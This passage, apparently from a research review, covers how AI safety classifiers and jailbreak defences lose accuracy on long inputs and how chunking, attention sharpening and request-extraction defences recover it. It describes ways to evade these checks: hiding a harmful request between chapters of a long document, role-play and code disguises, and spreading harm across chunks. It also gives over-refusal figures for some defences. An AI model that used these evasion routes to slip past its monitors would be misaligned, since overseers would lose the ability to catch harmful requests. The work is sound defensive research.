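| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Across all 15 classifiers, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while safe recall barely changed. The paper reports that safe recall fell by an average of 1.3 points, but its figures for the individual classifiers average to a rise of 1.3. The 15 classifiers include only 13 different models, because the researchers counted two from Alibaba's Qwen team twice, once with a strict setting and once with a loose one.

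A classifier can keep a stable safe recall on long inputs even when it can no longer tell safe inputs from harmful ones. ShieldGemma labelled every input of 32,768 words safe, so it had perfect safe recall but caught none of the harmful inputs. Llama Guard 4 labelled nearly all of them safe.

WildGuard failed differently. At the longest length, about 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format, which the researchers scored as wrong. This failure is less dangerous than labeling a harmful input "safe", because a developer can detect an unreadable output and block the input or check it again. But almost all of WildGuard's readable answers about harmful inputs were "safe" too.

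It is unclear why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up so much better than the other classifiers. It is the largest and reasons before it answers, but neither feature is enough by itself. GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning and lost 44 points, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and lost 48. Even GPT-OSS-SafeGuard missed 31% of the harmful passages at the longest length.

The losses also occurred with text other than Wikipedia. The researchers tested six of the classifiers on chat logs, computer code and Chinese text instead. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average unsafe recall fell by 41 points in the chat logs, 35 in the code and 33 in the Chinese text.

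### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes an input longer and also dilutes the harmful passage. If the passage has $|x|$ words and the whole input has $L$, the passage's share is

$$s = \frac{|x|}{L}$$

A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. To measure how much of the loss came from length alone, the researchers made a second set of inputs by repeating the harmful passage until it filled each one. The table shows average unsafe recall in percent.

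| Rest of the input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0 | 25.1 | −50.9 |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4 | 67.5 | −17.9 |

Length without dilution accounted for 18 points, about a third of the total loss. The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause. The comparison supports this but probably overstates dilution's effect. The repeated passage also appears at the beginning and end of the input, where classifiers detect harm best, so some of the remaining 33 points may be due to position. Hundreds of copies of one passage also make an unnatural text, which may be unusually easy to flag. A cleaner test would keep every input at 32,768 words and vary the number of copies, starting from one.

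In another experiment, the researchers hid parts of harmful inputs, each about 8,000 to 32,000 words long, from six classifiers. The classifiers flagged 47.8% of the inputs when they saw the full text, 70.2% when they saw only the harmful passage, and 24.0% when they saw only an equal amount of filler. The researchers take the gap between 70.2% and 24.0% as evidence that the harmful text itself drives detection. The 24.0% rate also suggests that a good part of the measured recall on long inputs is luck, since the classifiers flagged those inputs without seeing the harmful passage.

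A simple classifier shows why the share can matter so much. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text, which makes it very cheap to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The most basic probe scores every token and takes the average. If the harmful tokens score $a$ on average and the others score $b$, the result is

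$$\text{score} = b + s(a-b)$$

A harmful request that makes up a thousandth of the input moves the score by only a thousandth of the difference between $a$ and $b$. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks buried in very long inputs. The long inputs were mostly computer code, and similarly built harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Larger classifiers can read a long input whole and still avoid most of this loss. Kramár and colleagues also gave the same job to general-purpose Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.4% and 55.4%. However, the short and long tests used different attacks. The request in the long inputs also came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, so few requests would have been deep in the middle.

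Long inputs can also make a classifier less accurate when little harmless text surrounds the harmful content. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a classifier that compares the internal activity a prompt produces in a model with that of 50 harmless and 50 harmful stored examples. Its accuracy score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on those above 1,000. The long prompts were harmful throughout, since a separate method detected the harm about equally well in their first, middle and last sections. The stored examples were all short, and adding a second set of longer ones raised the score to 0.722, so much of the loss came from comparing long prompts with short examples.

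### Position and the subject of the filler

Classifiers in *LongGuard* detected harmful passages better at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle. For user messages, the difference in unsafe recall grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. For replies, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and detection was best at the beginning at every length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were much less sensitive to position than most of the other classifiers.

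The recall advantage for harmful passages at the end of a user message shrank at the longest input length. Recall for these passages fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. The researchers link this drop to unreadable outputs. An input of 32,768 words is also about 44,000 tokens, which may have exceeded some classifiers' context windows.

The position results are fairly good news for a system that combines an input classifier with a chatbot, because the classifier works well on harmful requests at the beginning of the input, where the chat models that Shah and colleagues tested gave harmful answers most often. The classifier is weaker in the middle, but those models also gave fewer harmful answers there.

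Classifiers detected harmful passages slightly better when the filler was on the same subject, whereas related text often makes chat models less likely to refuse. Unsafe recall was 2 to 4 points higher with related filler than with random filler at every length, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only clear exception. The researchers suggest that text about a risky subject keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. This would also explain the difference from chat models, since a classifier doesn't fulfil requests and may react mainly to the subject rather than to how legitimate the request looks.

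The results for retrieved documents are less clear. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on questions and 8.4% of those on replies. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% went from right to wrong. With random passages instead of relevant ones, four of the five classifiers changed fewer verdicts on replies, which suggests that related text is more disruptive. But the percentages of changed verdicts include changes in both directions, so they do not directly contradict the small gain in recall in *LongGuard*.

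The first passage caused most of the changes, and going from one passage to ten added few more. Dilution alone doesn't easily explain this, because a short question's share of the input keeps shrinking as passages are added. One possible reason is that retrieval prompts normally keep the question at one end of the input, where classifiers detect harm best.

She and her colleagues also tested harmless questions that sound dangerous. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on these questions, and most of those changes were corrections. Harmless reference text therefore seems to push classifiers towards "safe" whatever the question, which fits the slight rise in safe recall on long inputs. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for most of them. But for four of the five classifiers, mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining changes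 on harmful questions.

### Checking a long input in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, an obvious repair is to give the classifier less text at a time. Chunked detection does this in three steps:

1. Split the input of $L$ words into pieces of $W$ words, which makes $N = \lceil L/W \rceil$ pieces.
2. Run the classifier on each piece separately.
3. Label the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe.

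If $f(c_i)$ is 1 when the classifier labels piece $i$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, the verdict on the whole input is

$$F(x) = \max_{1 \leq i \leq N} f(c_i)$$

A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but up to 78% of a 128-word piece. The pieces in *LongGuard* do not overlap, so with 128-word pieces, a boundary would split about three-quarters of randomly placed 100-word passages. Detection still improved greatly, so part of a passage is often enough to reveal the harm. Starting a new piece every 64 words would keep more passages whole but double the number of checks.

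The researchers chose the size of the pieces according to the input's length and whether the text was a message or a reply. They also ran the classifier on the whole input first and accepted any "unsafe" verdict. Using a single fixed size for the pieces raised the average score on five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure raised it only slightly further, to 83.6.

On the main benchmark, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines unsafe recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct:

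$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chunked detection, which splits the input into pieces and classifies each one, raised the average F1 score of six classifiers from 64.9 to 82.0. On 32,768-word inputs, using 256-word pieces raised the score from 40.2 to 78.1, recovering most of the loss from length. On 256-word inputs, splitting made the results slightly worse.

The average score across the five test sets rose by 40 points for NVIDIA's NemotronGuardV3 and 26 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by less than 2 points for the strict Qwen classifier and did not improve for PolyGuard, but both already handled long inputs relatively well.

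Two of the five test sets contain only attacks, so a classifier that flags everything would score 100% on them. With chunked detection, all six classifiers scored 100% on long many-shot jailbreaks. They no longer missed these attacks, but the result doesn't show how many harmless inputs of the same length they would have blocked.

### False alarms add up

Every extra piece gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. An input of 32,768 words in pieces of 128 requires 256 checks. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a completely harmless input is

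$$1-(1-0.001)^{256} \approx 0.23$$

If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces, the formula predicts that it will wrongly flag 23% of documents. To keep the rate for documents at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 25,000. Errors tend to cluster in the same few documents, which makes the rate for whole documents lower than the formula predicts. A harmless medical text, for example, may contain a dozen passages that look dangerous.

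In *LongGuard*, the average false-alarm rate across all lengths rose from 16.9% to 29.4% when inputs were split into chunks. The increase was much larger for long inputs. At 32,768 words, the rate was about 16% without splitting (calculated from the safe recall of the same six classifiers), 34.9% with 512-word chunks, and 57.7% with 128-word chunks.

Most of these errors must come from the filler. With 128-word pieces, the rate was already 17.8% for the shortest inputs, which have only two pieces. If the other 254 pieces of a long input each produced a false alarm with probability $q$, independently of one another, then

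$$1-(1-0.178)(1-q)^{254} = 0.577$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.26%. This is a rough estimate, since it treats six different classifiers as one. But the filler is encyclopedia text that had already passed a safety screen, so ordinary documents such as crime reports or medical notes could well do worse.

The rise from 16.9% to 29.4% may also understate the problem. The researchers counted an unreadable answer about a harmless input as a false alarm, and shorter pieces can prevent such answers. On one of the other test sets, the false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The procedure never overturns an initial "unsafe" verdict, so it could only remove false alarms that came from unreadable answers. A similar improvement on the main benchmark may have hidden some of the additional false alarms.

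More than half of the benchmark's inputs are harmful, so the F1 score understates how serious these errors would be in practice. If one in 1,000 long documents contained a harmful passage, a classifier with a 29.4% false-alarm rate would flag about 294 harmless documents for every harmful one it could catch. The false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, because many of the benchmark's harmless passages are meant to look dangerous. Even so, a developer could not sensibly block every document that these classifiers flag, but could have a stronger model check the flagged documents.

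Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement, with a probe that classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a Gemini model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run, although the margins of error were wide.

Their results also show that developers can reduce dilution without causing so many false alarms. The table gives error rates in percent for five probes. A miss is an attack that the probe labelled safe, and the false alarm rates are for harmless inputs of up to about a million tokens.

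| How the probe combines its token scores | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the input | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest single scores, without retraining | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

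Taking the highest scores has the same weakness as chunked detection, since a longer input contains more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens first keeps one odd token from raising an alarm by itself. Training on long inputs worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. These probes target only cyberattacks, and the harmless inputs were ordinary coding requests, so detection would be harder for a general classifier facing borderline material.

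Windows also helped the classifier that Ronchetti studied. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised its accuracy score on long prompts from 0.722 to 0.828. Requiring two high scores may guard against a single mistaken one, but it could also make the classifier miss a harmful passage that fits within one window.

### Sharpening the classifier's attention

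Attention-head sharpening leaves the input whole and changes how the classifier reads it. A language model has many attention heads, each of which divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. Only a few heads focus on the harmful passage. In the six classifiers studied, the top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention that the passage received.

To find these heads, the researchers used inputs in which they knew where the harmful passage was. They compared the attention each head gave to an average token in the passage with what it gave to an average token of filler:

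$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}} / n_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

$A$ is the head's total attention to each part, and $n$ is the number of tokens in that part. The researchers ranked the heads by $\sigma$ at each length and selected those that consistently ranked near the top. They did this only once, so the classifier can check a new input without being given the location of the harmful text.

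The classifier then runs as usual, except that the selected heads divide their raw attention scores $z$ by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 before turning them into weights:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Dividing by a small $\tau$ widens the differences between scores. Suppose that one harmful token has a raw score of 3 and 1,000 filler tokens have a score of 0. The harmful token normally gets about 2% of the attention:

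$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 1000} \approx 0.02$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the harmful token's score becomes 6 and its share of attention rises to 29%. Sharpening helps only if the head already scores the harmful token above the filler. If a filler token scores highest, sharpening takes attention away from the harmful token.

The table compares the two repairs, using averages for six classifiers. The scores at 32,768 words are for the best fixed setting of each method.

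| Measure | No repair | Chunked detection | Attention-head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, all lengths | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| F1 score at 32,768 words | 40.2 | 78.1 | 56.2 |
| False-alarm rate, % | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one check | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

Sharpening caused fewer false alarms and needed less processing than chunked detection, but it recovered less than half as much on the longest inputs. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, so a developer cannot use it with a closed classifier from another company. Chunked detection works with any classifier, but it processes nearly three times as many tokens, partly because it checks the whole input first and probably also because each piece needs its own copy of the classifier's instructions. The classifier can check the pieces in parallel, so the delay for the user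 may increase much less than the token count does.

Sharpening looks like the better choice at moderate lengths for applications where false alarms are a serious problem. At 4,096 words, the best fixed setting scored 74.2, compared with 79.8 for the best chunked setting and 59.8 with no repair.

### How the pieces relate

Chunked detection ignores how the pieces of a text fit together. A long reply might quote an extremist slogan in one paragraph and explain in the next why it is false. If the quotation and the explanation fall in different chunks, a classifier may flag the whole reply.

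In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) try to keep this information when classifying long outputs. RST stands for rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate to each other, for example as a claim and its evidence or as a contrast. Their method identifies these relations, then follows them to combine the classifier's scores for separate segments step by step, instead of flagging the reply because of one segment. It needs no further training, and Zhang and Wan report better detection and significantly fewer false alarms for a range of classifiers. If these results hold for inputs as long as those in *LongGuard*, the method would address the main drawback of chunked detection.

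*Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking pieces separately can also miss harm that is visible only when several pieces are read together. Using smaller pieces would therefore not help with requests that the main model has to infer.

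## Defences that find the request and judge it alone

Chunked detection has to check every part of a long input because any part could be the harmful one. Request isolation looks only for what the user is asking and judges that apart from the surrounding text. It tries to turn a buried request back into a short, plain one, which models refuse more reliably. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model called the extractor reads the whole input and states in a sentence or two what the user wants.
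2. A judge, which can be the main model or a safety classifier, reads only that statement and decides whether the system should help.
3. If the judge approves, the main model answers the original input with the full text in view. Otherwise the software returns a refusal.

### Two requests about one report

Suppose two people each paste a 20,000-word report on money laundering, about 27,000 tokens, into a chatbot. One, a bank employee, wants a list of the report's recommendations for banks. The other wants help hiding drug profits in property and types that request between two chapters. The token counts below cover reading only and assume the judge's input, including its instructions, takes 200 tokens.

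| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| What the extractor passes on | List the report's recommendations for banks | Explain how to hide drug profits in property |
| Judge's decision | Answer | Refuse |
| Extractor's input | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Judge's input | 200 | 200 |
| Main model's input | 27,000 | 0 |
| Total | 54,200 | 27,200 |

The harmful request takes about as much compute to read as it would without the defence, and the system doesn't have to write an answer. The bank employee's request takes twice as much compute to read. Almost all requests are harmless, so nearly all of the extra compute would be spent on legitimate users' requests.

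An application with separate fields for the question and the document could skip the extractor and send the question straight to the judge. This would add almost no computation, but it would miss a request that the user had pasted into the document field.

### Early versions

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes a version in which the main model does every step itself. The model first states the essential intention behind the query, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then uses that stated intention to give an answer that follows its safety policy. The whole prompt is still in the model's context when it decides what to do, so it doesn't really judge the request in isolation.

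In later tests, intention analysis blocked most attacks but greatly lowered models' scores on harmless prompts. Kim and Harris (2025), in *Context Misleads LLMs*, measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 100 harmless prompts. Intention analysis cut that rate from 90% to 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 62% to 1% for Llama-2-7B. Caution alone seems unlikely to cause such a large drop. The judge may have compared the model's statement of intention, rather than its final answer, with the older model's reply.

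In back-translation, also from 2024, the main model drafts an answer, a language model infers what request would have produced it, and the main model then receives that inferred request by itself. If it refuses, the software discards the draft. One advantage for long inputs is that the inference step reads only the draft. But the system has to write an answer before checking anything, and an accurate summary of an extremist pamphlet could look like the reply to a request for propaganda.

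Both methods were designed for short jailbreak prompts, not long documents, as was a recent relative of back-translation. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer at intervals while the model is writing it. The system matches short stretches of the prompt with similar stretches of the answer and treats the matching text as the user's likely intention. It stops the answer if that text strongly activates the model's internal pattern for refusal. Attack success on HarmBench fell to about 5%. A long report would strain the method, because it calculates the distance between every pair of stretches in the prompt. A 27,000-token prompt would require a table of about 729 million distances for each length of stretch.

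### Extracting the core

*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the main model answer twice. An extractor first reduces the prompt to a single line, the core. The main model answers the core alone, then answers a second prompt in which the core appears both before and after the full text. If either answer is a refusal, or a safety check finds harm in either, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the second answer, which can draw on the full text.

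Hu and colleagues tested CCFC only on short attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 88% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% to 6% with CCFC. The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. On Llama-2-7B, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 2%. Quality scores for 500 ordinary instructions hardly changed. They did not measure how often CCFC refuses legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

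Two parts of CCFC's design could cause problems with documents. The extractor's instructions tell it to find a harmful request, and all three of its worked examples are harmful, so it might read harm into an innocent question about a report on crime. The core-only prompt also leaves out the document. If the bank employee's core is "list the report's recommendations", the model may well apologise and say it cannot see the report. CCFC detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could mistake the apology for a refusal and reject the employee's request.

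Kim and Harris remove the surrounding text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extract the main prompt, and the protected model receives only that. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of one attack fell from 98% to 10%, and the quality of harmless answers did not change on any of the three models they tested. They trained the extractor to return harmless prompts unchanged. With the bank employee's message, the extractor would have to write out all 27,000 tokens of the report, which takes far longer than reading them. Their tests, too, used only short attacks.

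*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that restating a request helps a judge. The system writes five versions of a prompt, each more direct than the original, and four small models score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. The system blocks the prompt if any version's average score reaches 6, and lets it through unchanged if every version scores below 3. Otherwise, it adds a warning, and it replaces the original with the riskiest rewrite if rewriting raised the average risk.

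The table shows the results, in percent, with and without the rewrites on a Llama 3 model without its safety training and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model with safety training.

| Measure | Llama 3, rewrites | Llama 3, no rewrites | DeepSeek, rewrites | DeepSeek, no rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 91.4 | 50.7 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Over-refusal | 8.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

Six versions give the system more chances to block a prompt than one does, so it should block somewhat more attacks even if the rewrites are no clearer. But the extra chances should also have raised over-refusal, which did not rise. The attacks were again short. In its current form, the system could not handle the 20,000-word report, because one of its scorers, Gemma 2 9B, has a context window of only 8,192 tokens.

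### Checking what extraction leaves out

Extracting a request can lose the detail that makes it harmful. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses that loss as a warning sign. One model turns the prompt into a structured outline, a second rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third compares the rebuilt prompt with the original. If important content has disappeared or become vague, the system blocks the prompt. A separate audit checks the original in parallel and can block it for being openly unsafe.

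Across nine sets of attacks on Qwen2.5-72B, the defence cut the average success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. Attackers who could keep revising their prompts against the defence succeeded 4% to 22% of the time. Yin and colleagues tested short prompts and excluded retrieved documents and tools.

The benefit of the outline depends heavily on how the attacker hides the request. By itself, the outline check cut the success rate of requests disguised as computer code from 15.2% to 0.4%, but it barely changed the rate for role-play prompts in ordinary prose, which went from 42.8% to 42.3%. A plain sentence between two chapters of a report is more like the role-play prompts than the disguised code, so most of the protection would probably have to come from the audit, which processes the whole text as any other classifier does. The outline check might also wrongly flag a long report as deceptive, because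 an outline of 20,000 words inevitably omits most of the content.

Unlike request isolation, the essence-based defence in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts a prompt's method of attack, such as role play, rather than what the user wants. It calls this method the "essence". The researchers first had a language model describe the methods in a collection of known jailbreaks, and they stored the descriptions in a searchable database. When a new prompt arrives, the model describes the prompt's attack method, retrieves up to five similar entries and uses them as examples when judging the prompt. If it finds no similar entries, it judges the prompt without examples.

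With Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, this cut the attack success rate to 5.7%, compared with 25.4% for intention analysis. But the tests used short attacks. Someone who attaches a report to a harmful question may not be using any recognisable method, in which case the database would not help.

### Safety reminders on long documents

Adding safety instructions to the prompt is among the simplest of these defences, and the only one with results on long documents. Lu and colleagues added such instructions to the prompts in their benchmark and reran four models. A self-reminder tells the model to answer responsibly, and goal prioritisation tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The table gives safety rates in percent.

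| Input and added instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, none | 73.7 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Long, none | 40.4 | 37.1 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Short, self-reminder | 95.7 | 93.6 | 85.6 | 95.0 |
| Long, self-reminder | 87.4 | 76.3 | 45.6 | 60.2 |
| Short, goal prioritisation | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Long, goal prioritisation | 95.2 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 84.4 |

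These are very large improvements from a few extra sentences. Lu and colleagues stress that a significant gap between short and long inputs remains, especially in the open models, and suggest training on long safety data to close it. Part of that gap arises because a long case needs two safe responses. With goal prioritisation, squaring GPT-4o's short score gives 95.8%, almost exactly its long score. The same calculation leaves about 4 points unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 for Qwen2.5-7B.

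The short scores also indicate how much request isolation could achieve on this benchmark. If a perfect extractor passed each instruction to Llama-3.1-8B without the document, the model would respond safely about 74% of the time. Goal prioritisation reached 84% with the document left in, so isolation would need a better judge than the unaided model to beat it. If the judge's instructions included goal prioritisation, the score might reach about 96%, 12 points above goal prioritisation alone for Llama-3.1-8B but only 3 points above it for GPT-4o.

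However, Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and every instruction in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The improvement may also be smaller for documents much longer than those in the benchmark, since Lowet and Kurzeja found that a safety instruction lost its benefit as the text after it grew longer. Developers can combine a reminder with other simple measures, such as raising the reasoning effort or placing the request last.

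### Summarising or filtering the document

Lu and colleagues also suggest shortening the document to its main points or removing passages about harmful topics, but they tested neither as a defence. Their automated judge does use a summary of the document, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 89.6%, or by 12 answers in 500, when they removed the summary. This is modest evidence that a summary helps a model assess an answer, but it is not evidence that a summary helps a model refuse.

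The paper's own length test suggests that summaries would help some models much more than others. GPT-4o lost most of its safety with the first 500 words of related text, so a 500-word summary might leave it about as unsafe as the full document would. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew, so they should benefit more. A summary is also useless to someone who needs a translation or an exact quotation.

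*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that even a few inappropriate passages can badly damage an answer, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Harmless passages on the same subject can also weaken refusals, and a filter for harmful content would leave those in place. The filter might also remove passages that a moderator or lawyer needs to discuss.

### When extraction goes wrong

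The extractor has to read the same long text that causes trouble for the main model, but its task is easier in one way, because it only has to report a request, not refuse it. The best models of 2026 can find a single sentence in a very long input, so a strong extractor should usually find the request. Using a small extractor to save money could make the system less safe and less useful. When Xiang and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama-3.1-8B in their defence, attack success rose from 5.7% to 25.9% and over-refusal from 2.2% to 17.2%.

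A defence can find the right sentence and still fail if the extractor also adopts the sentence's framing. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a request about breaking into government databases was wrapped in a story about a video game. The extractor kept the story, and neither the answer to the full prompt nor the answer to the extracted request was a refusal. The system stopped the request only because the safety check found harmful content in the first answer.

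If the extractor misses a harmful request, the judge approves whatever else the extractor found, and the main model then answers the original input. The system is no less safe than it was without the defence, but the operator has run an extra check for no benefit. In Kim and Harris's method, the protected model never receives a request that the extractor misses. This is safer, but legitimate requests can be lost in the same way.

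Some inputs contain several requests. If a message asks for a recipe, a poem and help with fraud, an extractor limited to one line may drop the request for help with fraud. The extractor should return a list, and the judge should assess each item. There is some reason for optimism, because Yang, Shi and colleagues eliminated harmful answers in their distractor test by training a small model to summarise what the user wants before answering. Isolating the request offers little protection when the harmful plan is scattered through a document and the user asks only a neutral question about it, because the extractor would pass on only that harmless question.

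### Context that changes the verdict

"Translate this into French" is harmless by itself, so a judge given only the request would approve it whether the attached text is a recipe or instructions for an attack. Judging the request alone can also make it look worse than it is. A forum moderator has a good reason to ask how an extremist group recruits, but the question looks more suspicious if the extractor leaves that reason out.

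Giving the judge a sentence about the document and the user's stated purpose restores some of the missing context. But it also partly undoes the isolation, because a respectable document or a claimed profession may have weakened the original refusal. A reasonable compromise is to include both but label the purpose as unverified, so that the judge can assess whether the answer would be acceptable even if the user were lying.

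Researchers have measured over-refusal for several of these defences, though only on short prompts. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Xiang and colleagues tested Qwen-Plus on similar questions and on ordinary requests disguised with jailbreak techniques. Yin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on a mixture of ordinary and suspicious-looking requests. The table gives over-refusal in percent, and a dash means there is no figure. The prompts differ, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

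| Defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – | 0.1 |
| Intention analysis | 38.3 | 34.9 | – |
| Self-reminder | – | 12.5 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Goal prioritisation | – | – | 5.4 |
| SRD-GUARD | 12.0 | – | – |
| Essence-based defence | – | 2.2 | – |
| DoubtProbe | – | – | 1.9 |

Intention analysis refused more than a third of the harmless requests in both tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the disguises misled the model about what users wanted. The newer defences did much better, so examining a user's intention does not have to cause over-refusal. None of these tests included a long document, where an extractor could lose the most context.

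### The cost of each stage

DoubtProbe added 5% to the response time, compared with 18% for goal prioritisation and about 22% for self-reminders. Its delay was smaller because its checks run while the main model writes, and the software holds the answer back until they finish. The measurement used just ten short prompts, and a long document would change these figures. The table counts how many times each system would have to read the bank employee's report in full, including the main model's own reading and assuming that the rewrites in SRD-GUARD leave the report out.

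| Method | Full readings of the report |
|---|---|
| Self-reminder or goal prioritisation | 1 |
| Request isolation in three steps | 2 |
| CCFC | 2 |
| Essence-based defence | 3 |
| DoubtProbe | 4 |
| SRD-GUARD | 6 |

Running checks in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of text processed. Processing the 27,000-token report four times takes 108,000 tokens of input, not counting DoubtProbe's attempt to rebuild it. A developer could limit this by starting with a reminder and a check of the question field, and running the extractor only when the user's request is mixed into the document.
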